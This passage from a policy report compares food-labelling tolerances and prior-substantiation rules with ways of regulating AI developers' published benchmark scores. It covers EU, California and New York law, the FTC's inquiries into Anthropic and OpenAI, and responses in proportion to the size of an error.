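A general-purpose model such as Astra is not in itself a high-risk system, so Article 15 does not cover its launch page. Under separate rules, its developer must document how it tested the model. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. For example, testers should draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could.

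The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may run its own evaluations when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. This is the closest power in these laws to a food authority's right to take a sample. But the Office would use it to check whether a developer had met its duties, so a wrong GPQA Diamond score on a launch page would not normally prompt an evaluation.

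California's SB 53 covers false statements more directly. It bars developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, from making "materially false or misleading statements" about catastrophic risk, and large developers also may not make them about the safety frameworks they must publish (DLA Piper, 2025). The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably protect a developer that misconfigured a test despite taking proper care.

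California's frontier model law requires a large developer to publish the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the developer can do so in a system card. A dangerous-capability score in the card may therefore be part of a legally required report, unlike a mathematics score in the same card. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

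New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law bans false or misleading statements and requires a report with each new frontier model. For developers in general, the report must cover details such as release date, languages and intended uses, but it need not include benchmark scores.

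Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty under the New York law at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York and California both count a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a first penalty would be less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

### The FTC's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

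The FTC is also investigating two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency began investigating in the summer and has confirmed that it is looking into possible consumer protection violations. It sent the subpoenas on 14 October. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and demands documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing.

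On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). People at other AI companies also received demands. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

None of these reports mentions benchmark scores. Marketing materials could include launch pages, but the probe would not necessarily cover the scores on them. The FTC has not announced any findings against either company.

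### Evidence beforehand or a test afterwards

The Workado order is an example of prior substantiation, which requires a company to hold evidence for a claim before making it. Food law mostly relies instead on a tolerance and spot checks after the product goes on sale. The two approaches catch different mistakes. If a hidden software fault made a developer's score wrong, a developer with good records would still satisfy a substantiation rule as long as its methods met the accepted standard, but it could fail a spot check. A developer that correctly guessed a score would pass the spot check but fail the substantiation rule.

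A tolerance gives developers more certainty than a substantiation rule. Under the tolerance suggested earlier, a developer that declares 90% knows it will fail a check on 250 fresh questions if it scores below 86.9%, and it can calculate the chance of that in advance. A substantiation rule depends on judgment. Under a 1984 policy statement, the FTC decides how much evidence is enough by weighing factors such as the type of claim, the harm if it is false, the cost of the evidence and what experts consider reasonable. Experts on AI testing often disagree, as they did over the right harness for ARC-AGI-3. Both of Astra's main scores on that benchmark had evidence behind them, so either would have satisfied a rule that only required evidence, unless the way OpenAI presented it misled customers.

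A tolerance provides certainty only after a regulator has done the work of setting test conditions for each benchmark. A regulator can require substantiation immediately, including for a company's private benchmarks, as long as it can see the records.

Requiring developers to substantiate their scores is also cheaper for the regulator than spot checks. Most developers already run the tests, so they would mainly have to keep the results. The evidence against Workado was on a public website. A spot check costs little for a multiple-choice test, but each of ARC Prize's runs of Astra cost at least $17,332. If budgets are tight, spot checks may become as rare as the FDA's laboratory tests of food. Requiring records doesn't remove that problem, because records deter nobody if the regulator never reads them.

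### Scores at the edge of the tolerance

A tolerance could tempt developers to overstate their scores slightly. If a model's true score is 88.5% and its developer declares 90%, the declared score would pass a 250-question check about 79% of the time. If the regulator penalises only developers that fail two independent tests, this developer would be penalised about 4.5% of the time, compared with 0.25% for one that declared 90% honestly. Many companies would accept that risk for a higher ranking.

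The EU's rule against declaring food values at the edge of the tolerance band is hard to enforce with a single test. For AI scores, records like those in the Workado order would solve this problem. If the developer's own runs averaged 88.5%, the declared score should be 88.5%, and an inspector could confirm that from the logs. The tolerance would then apply only to the checker's result.

Substantiation and tolerances therefore work better together. The developer would keep records of every run and declare the average score, or state clearly that it had chosen the highest. The checker would rerun a small sample of scores, and a result outside the tolerance would give the regulator a reason to ask for the records. Smaller developers could find the record-keeping a burden, so the regulator could reasonably require less of them for scores on ordinary capabilities than for scores on dangerous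 ones.

### The risk that developers stop publishing

Developers publish most benchmark scores voluntarily. If they can be penalized for a wrong score but not for a missing one, their lawyers may prefer to publish nothing. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* makes this objection to the law, fearing that its ban on false statements will discourage companies from talking about catastrophic risk at all. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces this danger, but a company that says nothing also avoids any dispute over what was reasonable.

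Developers are probably less likely to stop publishing capability scores, because these help to sell models. A developer that dropped them would leave customers to rely on its competitors' charts. But it could replace the numbers with phrases such as "our most capable model yet", which are much harder to disprove. The Pieces settlement creates a similar incentive, because the company must explain a metric only if it advertises one.

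Safety scores have less commercial value, and a bad one can drive away customers or bring restrictions. A regulator should therefore make a short list of them compulsory before it penalises errors, as food law did for fat, sugar and salt. For voluntary scores, it could promise not to penalise a developer that promptly corrects an honest mistake. Canada's 20% tolerance for voluntary nutrition labels had a similar aim.

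### Responses in proportion to the error

Treating every wrong score as fraud would give AI developers more reason not to publish scores. In food control, a result outside the tolerance first leads to an assessment. The European Commission's June 2012 draft lists ten factors for deciding whether to act and how severely. Most of these factors have a close equivalent for AI scores.

| Factor for food | Equivalent for an AI score |
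|---|---|
| Size and direction of the error | How far the score was off, and whether the error flattered the model |
| High natural variation | Noise between runs |
| Difficulty of measuring the nutrient in that food | Sensitivity to the harness or an AI grader |
| Results for most samples from the lot | Other runs of the same model version |
| Validity of the process behind the declared value | Whether the developer tested under suitable conditions and reported its runs fairly |
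| The company's own monitoring | Retests after updates, and checks for cheating and contamination |
| Earlier problems or sanctions | Earlier wrong scores, and who discovered them |

Allowing for nutrient breakdown in storage makes less sense when applied to AI scores, because a hosted model changes only when someone changes it. A developer should therefore get little credit for saying that a score was right before an update.

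These factors would lead to different responses in past cases. OpenAI's first HealthBench Professional score for Astra was too low, but the company corrected it and recorded the reason, so a regulator would have no reason to punish it. The hallucination rate that went from 4.2% to 2% and back would justify a request for the records, because OpenAI never explained the change. The draft likewise lets authorities ask manufacturers for the reasons behind a deviation. Meta advertised a Llama 4 score from a version it did not release, but disclosed that the version was experimental, so a warning and a new score for the released model would have been proportionate. Workado had run no tests and sold subscriptions using a figure that did not apply to its customers' text, which justified a binding order.

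When an AI score fails a check, the first step could be a second test, followed by a correction as prominent as the original claim. Fines would be reserved for developers that hid contrary results, refused to hand over records or repeated the same error. A regulator should move faster when a developer has understated a dangerous capability, because people may be relying on safeguards that are too weak. It could restrict access to the model during the second test and decide who was to blame later.
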